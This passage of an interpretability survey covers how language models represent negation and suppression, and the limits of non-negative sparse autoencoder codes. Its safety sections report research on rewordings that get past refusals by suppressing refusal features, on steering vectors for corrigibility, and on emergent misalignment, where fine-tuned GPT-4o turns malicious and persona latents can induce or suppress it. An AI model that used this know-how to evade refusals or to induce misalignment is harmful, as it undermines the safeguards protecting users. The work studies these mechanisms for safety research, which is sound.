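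Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), models arrive at this reversal in stages. In early layers, the main direction related to truth separates true from false affirmative statements but puts negated ones on the wrong side. "Paris is not in France" would land among the true statements, because the claim without the "not" is true. At layer 7, this direction explains about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements. By the middle layers, the direction that works for both is the main one.

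To compute whether a statement is true, a model has to flip the truth value of the bare claim when "not" is present and keep it otherwise. Adding one contribution from the claim to another from "not" cannot do this, so the computation involves an interaction between the two. It is also uncertain whether truth forms a single axis. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 16 models, the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and that they were less opposed under the classifier that generalized better.

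### Instructions to avoid a concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied instructions not to mention something, such as "do not mention a bear", rather than claims that something is absent, such as "there is no bear here". In one example, the model has to describe an arctic environment and is told to include a white bear, told not to mention one, or given neither instruction. They used prompts like these for 17 concepts and trained classifiers to detect each concept in the activation vectors of Llama 3.1 8B.

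The concept stayed detectable when the model was told to avoid it. With activations averaged over all tokens, at the layer with the largest effect, the detection score was 0.16 with neither instruction, 0.79 with the instruction to avoid the concept and 0.76 with the instruction to include it. This is partly expected because the prompt contains the forbidden words, and the average includes the activations at those words. At the last token, the largest gap between the instruction to avoid the concept and neither instruction was smaller, with scores of 0.67 and 0.39 in layer 3. That gap shrank in later layers, while the score stayed high with the instruction to include the concept.

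Forbidding a description of the concept, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", instead of its name also raised the score above what it was with no instruction. The effect therefore doesn't depend on naming the concept, although a description also conveys it.

These results show that the information is present, but they don't establish that the model uses it, and Ramnauth and Scassellati call their evidence correlational. Texts written under instructions to avoid a concept never named it, but they were slightly closer to it in meaning than texts written without the instruction, by 0.012 on the similarity measure. Overall, the concept was less detectable when the model was told to avoid it than when it was told to include it. The study therefore didn't find the strong rebound known from psychology, in which trying not to think of a white bear makes people think of it more.

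*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) shows more directly how a model lowers the probability of a forbidden word. Qwen2.5-7B had to answer 2,500 prompts with one word while avoiding the obvious one, such as by completing "The capital of France is" without "Paris". The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when its probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was at least 0.8.

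Rana used the logit lens to follow these likely words through the 28 layers. When the model obeyed the ban, the forbidden word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell, as the suppression reading predicts. It ended at 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the ban. When the model disobeyed, the probability kept rising and ended at 0.86. In the last layer, attention lowered the word's logit by 1.2 when the model obeyed and by 0.8 when it didn't, while the MLP raised it by 9.7 and 12.4, respectively. Obeying therefore depended more on the MLP raising the logit less than on attention lowering it more. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes.

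A researcher therefore can't tell from an active latent for a concept whether the model is about to mention the concept, deny it or avoid it.

### Testing all four readings on the same prompts

Each of these studies tested only some of the readings, on its own prompts and at its own token positions, so their percentages can't show which mechanism matters most. A better experiment would test all four readings on the same prompts. At each layer and token, it would measure how much of the concept remains, how much of each alternative has appeared, and how much of the change is the same for every concept. It would then undo each of these changes separately and measure the effect on the answer.

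Researchers could also test "not lukewarm", which would separate reversal from construction because lukewarm lies near the middle of the temperature axis. Reversing a value near zero changes almost nothing, whereas construction should raise both "hot" and "cold". To address the dispute over sign, researchers could train a signed and a non-negative autoencoder on the same activations and check whether affirmative sentences have a negative amount of the "not" latent or none.

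Larger and newer models also need testing. Zhou and colleagues studied base models of about 7 billion parameters, and Nguyen, Yoon and their colleagues analyzed the internals of models with up to 12 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of repeated answers fell from 61% with 4 billion parameters to 37% with 27 billion, so the balance between the mechanisms may also change with size.

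## Components that suppress others, and what a silent feature can tell

Models suppress concepts in many texts that contain no "not". Zhou and colleagues found suppression in negated prompts, but components also hold one another back in ordinary chat and web text. A non-negative code has no negative coefficients in which to record this. How much it hides depends on which of three forms the suppression takes, shown here with made-up numbers:

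| Form of suppression | Example | What the coefficients show |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a feature at zero | Some features add 3 to its input and another takes away 4 | 0, the same as for a feature that nothing drove |
| Cancelling | One component writes 5 units of "Mary" and a later one writes −2 | 3 units of "Mary", if the dictionary describes the total |
| Lowering an output | An active feature lowers the logit of "yes" by 3 per unit | A positive amount of the feature, without its negative effect |

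### Holding a feature at zero

Suppose a chatbot has a unit that makes it reply "I cannot answer". The unit has a bias of 3 and receives −4 from a "known name" feature whenever the model recognises the name in a question. A ReLU turns any negative total into zero.

| Situation | Total before ReLU | Recorded activation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | 3 | 3 |
| Known name contributes −4 | −1 | 0 |
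| Known name contributes −40 | −37 | 0 |
| Bias of −1 and no suppression | −1 | 0 |

In each of the last three rows, the unit's recorded value is zero. The unit passes that same zero to the rest of the network, so the strength of the suppression doesn't affect the current answer. It does affect how the unit would respond if its inputs changed. An extra input of 2 would switch the unit on in the second row but not in the third. If the "known name" feature fell silent, the unit would rise to 3 in the second row but stay at zero in the fourth.

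A researcher can distinguish −1 from −37 by looking at the total before ReLU. But the second and fourth rows both total −1, so telling them apart requires separate sums for the positive and negative inputs. Signed coefficients would not distinguish these rows either, because both would be −1.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a circuit much like this one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Researchers usually call its units features, and each has a non-negative activation and an atom, like a latent. Using 30 million such features, they drew attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature raises or lowers others on one prompt.

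When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the graph, the apology traced back to a group of "can't answer" features. Features active on chat prompts in general switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activity. When the question was about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were silent or weaker. Features for known people and known answers had negative connections to the "can't answer" features.

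Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features directly. Raising the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Underspecified". But raising the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the edits had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Elsewhere in the work, inhibiting a feature means setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which no input could produce. So the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge.

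The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Inhibiting the known-answer features strongly enough made the model decline. A list of the active features on this prompt would include the known-answer features, but it would not show that they had prevented a refusal.

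This kind of suppression is additive in the unit's input but produces an interaction in its output. Suppose the 3 comes from the chat format, as in Claude, rather than from a bias. The input is then 0 with neither cause, 3 with the chat format alone, −4 with a known name alone, and −1 with both, so the interaction is −1 − 3 + 4 + 0 = 0. The corresponding outputs are 0, 3, 0 and 0, so their interaction is −3. The cut-off at zero causes this difference, as it did in the example of divisibility by 6.

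### Heads that write the reverse

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across cancelling in the residual stream while studying how GPT-2 Small predicts the last word of sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John visit a store, John hands someone a drink, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases.

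Wang and colleagues replaced each attention head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution for a similar sentence about three unrelated people. For three heads, this shrank Mary's lead over John. They called these heads name movers because the heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. For two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, the replacement increased Mary's lead. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. When the researchers passed names through these two heads and reversed the sign of the output, the name was among the five highest logits 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

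*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that head 10.7, which seems odd because it lowers the logit of the right answer, makes more sense when studied on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. This description fitted 80% of a sample of the completions that the head affected most.

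They also tested how much of the head's behaviour the description covers. They removed everything the head does except its response to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and they allowed that response only to lower those tokens' logits. What remained reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. This test keeps only negative amounts of each token's direction, the reverse of the usual rule for features.

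A non-negative dictionary trained on this head's own output can represent the head, because "less love" can be an atom with a positive coefficient there. A dictionary trained on the residual stream after the head receives only the "love" that remains.

Cancelling also distorts ablation experiments. Suppose the name movers add 5 to "Mary" and the negative heads take off 2, leaving 3. If a researcher removes the name movers, the negative heads no longer have a prediction to suppress, so the total falls to 0 rather than −2. The researcher measures an effect of 3 for components that contributed 5. In GPT-2 Small, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation after researchers removed the three name movers. McDougall and colleagues warn that methods which search only for components that help with a task may leave negative heads out of the explanation.

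It is still unclear why such heads form. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads hedge against confident mistakes, and McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 raises the model's confidence. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in other models, though it was weaker in the Pythia family.

GPT-2 Small also suppresses "John" through a group of heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads. These make the name movers attend less to "John", so they copy less of it, without any negative amounts being involved. A dictionary would record only that the name movers wrote a small amount of "John". "Not" had a similar effect on the head that helps to retrieve "Madrid".

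### Active features that lower an answer

An active unit can work mainly by lowering an output. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models prompts that contradicted what they had learned in training, for example suggesting "Italy" where the learned answer was "France". Ablating a group called entropy neurons showed that they suppress copying from the prompt. Their activity alone would not have revealed this, since it doesn't indicate which way they push the answer.

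A feature can also suppress an answer on some inputs and be silent on others, and its silence can change the model's behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies whether models can tell that someone has altered their activations, gives the clearest example. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B that they might inject a "thought", added a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" at layer 37, and asked whether the model detected anything. At their main setting, the model reported an injected thought in about 39% of trials with an injection and in no trials without one.

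They then looked for transcoder features that favoured "No" over "Yes" and called the 200 strongest ones gates. The top gate normally responds to text just before an emphatic "no". Many gates are most active when there is no injection, and their activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted. The features that suppress them, called evidence carriers, have negative connections to the gates and become more active as the injection gets stronger.

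Two non-negative carriers are enough to produce this pattern. Let s be the injected amount along one direction, and let one carrier have the activation ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(−s). A gate with the activation

ReLU(3 − 2·ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(−s))

is 3 when s is 0, 1 when s is 1 or −1, and 0 when s is 2 or −2. The carriers split the sign between them, and the gate responds to the size of the change in either direction. The real circuit is far more spread out, with hundreds of thousands of carriers that each contribute a little.

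Experiments support the role of the gates. Resetting the gates to their no-injection values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their lowered values on prompts without an injection produced false reports of an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activation for six example concepts.

By contrast, the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection. A researcher who looked only for features that promote "Yes" would have picked the wrong ones, because the model answers "Yes" largely when the features that promote "No" become less active. Most of this evidence comes from one model in an artificial task, so it illustrates the mechanism well but gives little indication of how common it is.

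### Negative connections between non-negative features

None of these examples requires a feature with a negative activation. A defender of non-negative codes can reply that inhibition belongs in the connections between features, as Lee and Seung assumed.

In the simplest case, the connection from one feature to another is the dot product of the first feature's atom and the pattern the second detects. If the atom is (1,0) and the pattern is (−4,1), the weight is −4, so the first feature inhibits the second even though neither can have a negative activation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper behind the study of Claude, multiplies each weight by the activation of the feature it comes from. These products can be positive or negative, and they add up to the receiving feature's input before its threshold.

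This reply is right about what a non-negative code can express. The code can describe a feature held at zero if connections are included, and an atom's effect on the logits shows whether an active feature suppresses an answer. It can also describe cancelling if the dictionary covers the components' separate outputs and not just their total. But under this reply, a list of active features and their labels is still an incomplete description, and someone who reads only that list will miss inhibition that the full circuit contains.

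### What tracing only active features leaves out

A description that includes connections between features can still miss a feature whose activation is zero. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs include only active features, roughly a hundred per token out of as many as 30 million, because a graph of all of them would be unreadable. The public tool *circuit-tracer* also computes the effects of non-zero features only. So when the "can't answer" features are completely suppressed, the negative connections into them are missing from the graph.

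Ameisen and colleagues suggest two ways around this limitation. One is to compare pairs of prompts, such as the questions about Batkin and Jordan, and examine features active on at least one of them. This works well if the researcher already suspects what is being suppressed, but the graphs were meant to let researchers explore without a hypothesis.

Their other suggestion is to look for silent features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the worked example, removing the "known name" feature raises the total from −1 to 3, so the search would find the "can't answer" unit. If two features each contributed −4, the total would be −5, and removing either one would leave it at −1, so the search would miss the unit. This could be a serious problem for circuits like the one in Gemma, where a great many carriers together suppress a gate.

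Connections computed across all prompts don't automatically solve the problem. Many of these weights are interference between unrelated features. Discarding weights between features that are rarely active together, as researchers are tempted to do, also discards the strongest inhibition, because two features are never active together if one reliably silences the other.

The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed. They can show what a head copied but not why it attended where it did, so they would miss the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, which addresses this gap but not the one for inactive features.

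*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers a better way to find features that fall. Its method multiplies how much a feature changes as the injection gets stronger by how much the feature affects the answer. If a gate falls by 3 and each unit of it lowers the lead of "Yes" over "No" by 2, its contribution is (−3)·(−2) = 6, the same as for a feature that rises by 3 and raises the lead by 2 per unit. The method sums these contributions from no injection to full strength. Calculating only at full strength could miss a gate that had already reached zero, since small changes in injection strength no longer affect it. The top gate stood out in this analysis too. Like pairs of prompts, though, the method needs a starting point at which the feature is active.

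Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, try to distinguish silent features that nothing drives from those that other features suppress. They measure a feature's drive, which is how well the residual stream matches the pattern it detects, and its suppression, which is the total negative input from active features. They also measure how often the model stops refusing harmful requests when they set the feature to zero. When they multiplied the activations of a feature's suppressors by eight, the feature's activation fell by 42% on average, compared with 6% when they did the same to random active features in the same layers. They report that rewordings that get past a model's refusals tend to suppress some of the features that refusal depends on.

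Swain and Dutta are right to measure suppression separately, but their measure of drive depends on it, because the residual stream already contains what the suppressors wrote. If the 3 in the worked example comes from other features, the drive is −1, not 3. They count a feature as suppressed only if its drive is positive, so they would miss a feature that others hold far below zero. The two measurements together can still distinguish the feature in the example from one with a drive of −1 and no suppression, because adding the suppression back to the drive gives 3 for the first and −1 for the second.

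Another problem with their combined score is that it multiplies drive and suppression, each measured relative to the average feature, so a feature far below average on both can score as high as one far above average on both. The score is safest to use alongside the separate drive and suppression values.

Swain and Dutta also consider only features that are active on a minimum number of refused requests, which excludes any feature that others suppress to zero on every prompt. Training wouldn't lead a dictionary to learn such a feature anyway, because it never helps to reconstruct anything. Features that become inactive only after fine-tuning are easier to find, since a dictionary can learn them from the original model.

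## A corrigibility vector misread through non-negative features

A zero in a non-negative code can also mislead someone who is interpreting a steering vector rather than an activation. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (NeurIPS workshop, 2024) studied this for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. In 2024 the obvious way to interpret a steering vector was to pass it through a sparse autoencoder and look up the labels of the active latents. Earlier attempts had produced lists in which some latents seemed unrelated to the behaviour. Mayne and colleagues traced this to two separate faults.

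### From 340 questions to one vector

They used 340 multiple-choice questions, mostly about changes to how an AI system behaves. One tells the model that it will be less helpful to free users from now on and asks whether it consents. Each question gives two prompts, one ending in the letter of the corrigible answer and the other in the letter of the alternative. The order of the answers is random, so the effect of the letter itself should average out.

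To compute the steering vector, Mayne and colleagues subtracted the activations at that letter for the alternative answer from those for the corrigible answer, then averaged the differences over 290 of the questions. They tested the vector on the other 50, using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. At each layer, they measured how much the model's preference for the corrigible answer grew as they added more of the vector. It grew fastest at layer 14, so they analysed the vector from that layer.

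They read the vector with a dictionary from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. The dictionary has 16,384 JumpReLU latents, about 173 of which are active at a time.

### A reading dominated by the bias

To see how much the encoder's bias (the constant in each latent's score) matters, Mayne and colleagues encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no features at all, and compared the five most active latents:

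| Latent | Corrigibility vector | All-zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | not in top five | 11.84 |

A reader who looked up the labels for the first column would mostly learn about the autoencoder rather than the corrigibility vector, because latents 4888 and 15603 also came first for the other six behaviours in the study, including sycophancy and refusal.

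The bias is large because ordinary activations share a component, regardless of the text, that pushes the score of latent 4888 far below zero. The encoder has learned a bias of about 86 to bring the total back near zero. Subtracting one prompt's activation from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the bias. The steering vector is also much shorter than an activation, so it has little influence on the total.

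Lengthening the vector doesn't help. The vector adds about 6 to the score of latent 4888 (95.04 − 89.06), so one ten times as long would add about 60, whereas offsetting the bias would take a contribution of about −86.

Mayne and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the reading reflects only the bias. Latent 12695 activates at 22.64 for the steering vector and at most 10.74 for the zero vector, so more than half of its activation must come from the steering vector itself. Comparing a reading with that of a zero vector is therefore an easy way to recover some information.

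### Zeros where the vector subtracts

The second fault would remain even without a bias. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it needs negative amounts of some features even if every activation contains only non-negative amounts. Suppose the activation for the corrigible prompt contains 3 units of feature A and 1 of feature B, and the activation for the other prompt contains 1 of A and 4 of B. The difference is 2 of A and −3 of B, but a non-negative code can give at best 2 and 0. Feature B then looks irrelevant, although it changed more than A.

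To estimate how common this is, Mayne and colleagues encoded the prompts themselves. Of the latents active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts with the non-corrigible answer. For each of the seven behaviours, they also took the 100 latents whose average activation differed most between the two kinds of prompt. Between 44 (survival instinct) and 58 (corrigibility) of the 100 differences were negative.

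These figures show that negative amounts are common, but not that steering depends on them. If each of the 100 signs were equally likely to be positive or negative, 40 to 60 negative ones would be unsurprising. A better test is to leave out the negative latents and check whether the vector still works.

In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda (2024) had already done something similar in GPT-2 XL. Their steering vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". They first built one using only the latents most active on the first prompt. Subtracting three to five latents that were active only on the second prompt drastically improved the steering. They could not explain why, since the first three of these latents seemed to concern the word "constantly" rather than weddings.

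The corrigibility study is a good argument against interpreting difference vectors with a code that allows only non-negative coefficients. But as with the earlier steering vector for tennis, negative coefficients in a difference vector don't show whether the concepts themselves have two opposite ends.

### A latent that neither kind of prompt activates

When an autoencoder can't assign a negative amount to one latent, it can assign a positive amount to another instead. Latent 14004 is strongly active on prompts with the non-corrigible answer and inactive on the corrigible ones, so the steering vector should contain a negative amount of it, but the autoencoder gives it 0. The direction of latent 14004 has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of latent 3517, an angle of about 145 degrees. Moving −1 unit along the first direction therefore also moves (−1) · (−0.82) = 0.82 units along the second.

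As a result, latent 3517 becomes active for the steering vector, although it is rarely active on either kind of prompt. A researcher would conclude that the vector adds what latent 3517 represents, when the more natural reading is that it removes what latent 14004 represents. The substitute is also inaccurate, since even the best multiple of latent 3517's atom differs from −1 unit of latent 14004's atom by √(1 − 0.82²), or 0.57.

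Mayne and colleagues ask whether the first reading is always wrong. Suppose, to simplify, that the two latents are exact opposites on one line, with 14004 active above zero and 3517 active below it, and that steering subtracts 2. A text that starts at 3 ends at 1, so latent 14004 falls and latent 3517 stays inactive. A text that starts at 0 ends at −2, so latent 3517 becomes active. Which of these happens depends on where the text starts, so it can't be predicted from the vector alone. Mayne and colleagues left the effect on behaviour to future research.

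### Five readings of one vector

By February 2025 a survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), was repeating both faults as accepted. The possible remedies give different answers even in a very simple case. Suppose that a steering vector consists of exactly −1 unit of the atom of latent 14004, that each latent detects its own atom, and that the JumpReLU thresholds are zero:

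| Method | Latent 14004 | Latent 3517 | Role of the encoder's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the vector | 0 | 0.82 | distorts both numbers |
| Take the dot product with each direction | −1 | 0.82 | none |
| Fit non-negative coefficients | 0 | 0.82 | none |
| Fit signed coefficients | −1 | 0 | none |
| Encode the prompts, then subtract | −1 | 0 | works as intended |

The dot product avoids the bias and keeps the signs, but it lists every direction that the vector resembles, so it counts one change twice. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ranks latents by dot product to interpret a vector trained in the same study. The top latents concerned function words and delimiters, and the logit lens showed partly different aspects of the vector.

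### Encoding the prompts before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues favoured the last method in the table. It gives the autoencoder only ordinary activations, and subtracting the codes afterwards allows negative amounts. They did not test it, and they noted that it involves two reconstructions, each with its own error. If each error has length 30 and the two are unrelated, their difference has length about 42, which may exceed the length of the steering vector. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the random part of this error, but not what the autoencoder misses every time. When Conmy and Nanda rebuilt their wedding vector this way, it steered notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones.

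Thresholds also distort changes in scores. With a threshold of 5, a rise from 4.9 to 5.1 becomes a rise from 0 to 5.1, so a tiny change looks large. A rise from −10 to 4 disappears because both scores become 0.

The method has nevertheless become common. *SAE-SSV* (2025) starts from the difference between two average codes and then optimises it. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) compares newer methods against a version that keeps the largest and smallest differences.

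The most detailed test partly goes against Mayne and colleagues. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) encoded examples of nine topics and attitudes, such as anger and praise, along with contrasting examples, and took the difference between the average codes. They dropped latents active on more than 1% of tokens, kept a few of the largest differences, and computed a steering vector predicted to produce them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines behaviour and coherence, their vectors averaged 0.47 on Gemma 2 2B, against 0.22 for ordinary difference-in-means. On Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 0.40 and 0.27.

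They reached these scores using only positive differences, because including negative ones often made steering worse. For praise, a latent for scepticism and criticism had a difference of −2.1, while the largest positive difference was 3.1. But some negative differences came from the choice of contrasting examples. The contrasting examples for conspiracy theories included a sentence about a weather forecast, so a latent for weather had a difference of −1.65, even though removing weather from a text is unlikely to make it more conspiratorial.

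A complete description of a vector can thus include changes that a good steering vector should omit. Closely matched prompts should produce fewer of these irrelevant changes, which may be why negative latents helped Conmy and Nanda. The corrigibility prompts are matched even more closely, but corrigibility was not among the nine tasks. Soo and colleagues also provide little evidence on this point, since they generated ten texts for each combination of positive and negative latents on two of the tasks. Their filter also removed the frequently active latents, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found mostly come in opposite pairs.

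### Fitting coefficients to the vector

Another remedy keeps the atoms but replaces the encoder with a search for coefficients. The DeepMind team that ran the wedding experiment described one such search, gradient pursuit. At each step, it picks the atom whose dot product with the unexplained part of the vector is largest, adjusts the coefficients of all atoms chosen so far to reduce the error, and sets any negative coefficients to zero.

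This removes the bias problem. The sign problem remains because the team added a step that removes negative amounts, to match the usual rule for autoencoders. The rule is easy to lift, since the classical versions choose atoms by the absolute value of the dot product and allow either sign. In the example, a signed search would choose latent 14004 first, because 1 is larger than 0.82.

With thousands of atoms, however, several signed codes may fit a vector about equally well, and the vector doesn't show which latents changed on the prompts. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) steers with signed combinations of atoms from a non-negative autoencoder. It warns that a useful combination does not show that a naturally active feature represents one meaningful concept.

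A reading is more credible when different methods agree on it. In *sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, three methods (gradient pursuit, a second fitting algorithm, and encoding the prompts first) selected the same two latents for a refusal vector in the small model Phi-3 Mini. Since gradient pursuit can return only positive amounts, the main parts of this vector were probably positive, and the sign rule probably left out little. For sycophancy in Gemma and Gemma 2, the same researchers found no sparse combination that reproduced the steering. Either the sign rule or a dictionary that lacks the relevant atoms could explain this.

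### Dictionaries for differences

A signed autoencoder could give latent 14004 an amount of −1. But if it were trained on ordinary activations, a steering vector would still be unlike anything it had learned to encode. Researchers would still need to encode the prompts first, which already allows negative amounts with an ordinary dictionary. The signed dictionary would then help mainly with quantities that have two opposite ends in the activations themselves. Newer public dictionaries still require features to be non-negative. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder it used for Gemma 3 produces non-negative JumpReLU features.

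Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) addressed the first fault in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* by training an autoencoder on differences between activations. Using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they contrasted medical with general text and unsafe with safe replies. For each contrast, they paired every activation from the first set with the most similar one from the second and took the difference. An autoencoder with only 16 latents and no decoder bias then learned to reconstruct these differences.

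Its latents are still non-negative, but the differences are all taken in the same direction, from the second set to the first. Training can therefore give "less criticism" a separate atom with a positive coefficient. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar design, also with a ReLU, for the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original.

In seven of eight combinations of model, layer and contrast, the atoms had more consistent effects on the model's replies than the ordinary steering vector did. For example, with medical text at layer 20 of Qwen, the average similarity between the concepts that appeared in different replies was 0.33 for the atoms and 0.21 for the steering vector. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences and found that part of this gain came from filtering the atoms.

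The filter also kept only atoms relevant to the first set of texts, and the judge measured consistency by looking for concepts that steering had introduced. An atom that works by removing something could fail both tests. The non-negative latents can represent such an atom, but this procedure for choosing and scoring atoms favours those that add concepts. The dictionary is also specific to one contrast, so a corrigibility vector would need its own.

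*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) explains a direction through texts instead of a dictionary. A language model then reads eight of those texts and tries to pick the vector's concept from ten candidates. The method did as well as its strongest rival on vectors for 334 text concepts and 119 behaviours. The behaviours come from the same collection of model-written questions as much of the data that Mayne and colleagues used. But the method was not trained on steering vectors either, and identifying a vector's overall concept doesn't reveal which features the vector adds and which it removes.

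## Features that fall when a model becomes misaligned

The corrigibility vector lost its negative part because researchers encoded a difference directly. In a second safety-relevant case, a non-negative dictionary captured decreases in feature activations, but the first analysis covered only increases.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it malicious on topics unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions with wrong answers in each of eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on one subject at a time. When asked how to make money quickly,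 a model trained this way might suggest selling counterfeit goods.

The misalignment score is the share of answers to 44 test questions that a grading model classifies as showing malicious intent or promoting illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o scored 0% before fine-tuning. Models trained on bad advice mostly scored around 60%, and one trained on insecure code scored about 20%. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not have this effect.

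### The latents that rose

Wang and colleagues looked for changes inside the model using a TopK autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They computed each latent's average activation on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, then ranked the latents by how much the average had risen.

They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents, adding its atom to the activations at every token. For the 40 latents with the strongest effect, they searched for the highest steering strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and compared the misalignment scores at that strength.

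The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Adding it raised the original model's misalignment score from 0% to 57%, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong latents respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

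### The latents that fell

Tom Dupré la Tour's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (OpenAI, December 2025) examined the other end of the same ranking, the 1,000 latents whose average activation had fallen most. He tested whether restoring each latent would realign the misaligned models by adding its atom at every token, at a fixed strength of 0.4 times the median length of an activation vector. He also tested whether subtracting the atoms from the original model would misalign it.

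The latent that had fallen most was also the best at realigning the models. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models tested. The other latents that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent.

Dupré la Tour called this latent the assistant persona. In ordinary documents, it activates on explanatory and instructional text. In chats, it is the most active latent on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Adding it made answers clear, neutral and practical.

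Six of the other nine strongest latents respond to answers or advice. The remaining three respond to sad news, quotations in official announcements, and formal documents, so "assistant persona" doesn't describe all the latents that fell.

The first analysis missed these latents because of how it ranked them, not because of the ReLU or TopK rule. As in the corrigibility study, non-negative activations can still decrease, so a ranking by absolute change could have included the latents that fell. A signed autoencoder would not have helped a researcher who looked only at the largest increases.

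### Why reversing a protective latent may do little

Many of the latents that could realign a misaligned model did little to misalign the original model when subtracted. The misaligned-persona latents could both misalign the original model and realign a misaligned one. OpenAI concludes that the persona latents drive misalignment, while the latents that fell protect against it.

This counts against treating the two groups as the ends of one good–bad axis. If a protective atom were the exact opposite of the toxic persona atom, subtracting it would misalign the model as much as adding the persona atom. The assistant latent also fails the test for a two-ended concept, because subtracting it made answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical" rather than malicious.

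A simple gate shows how a feature can prevent misalignment without being able to cause it. Let p be the amount of the toxic persona and a the amount of the assistant persona, and suppose that the strength of the misaligned behaviour is ReLU(p − ReLU(a)). With made-up values of p = 0 and a = 2 in the original model, and p = 3 and a = 0 in the misaligned one, steering by 4 units has these effects:

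| Steering | Original model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Persona: add in the original, subtract in the misaligned | 2 | 0 |
| Assistant: subtract in the original, add in the misaligned | 0 | 0 |

The assistant feature affects the behaviour only when the persona is present for it to suppress, so the two features interact. If the behaviour depended only on the difference p − a, subtracting 4 units of the assistant feature from the original model would also give 2.

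However, part of the asymmetry may come from how Wang and colleagues chose the latents. They selected the persona latents for their ability to misalign the original model, and the protective latents for their ability to realign the misaligned ones. They note that this could explain why the protective latents realign models better.

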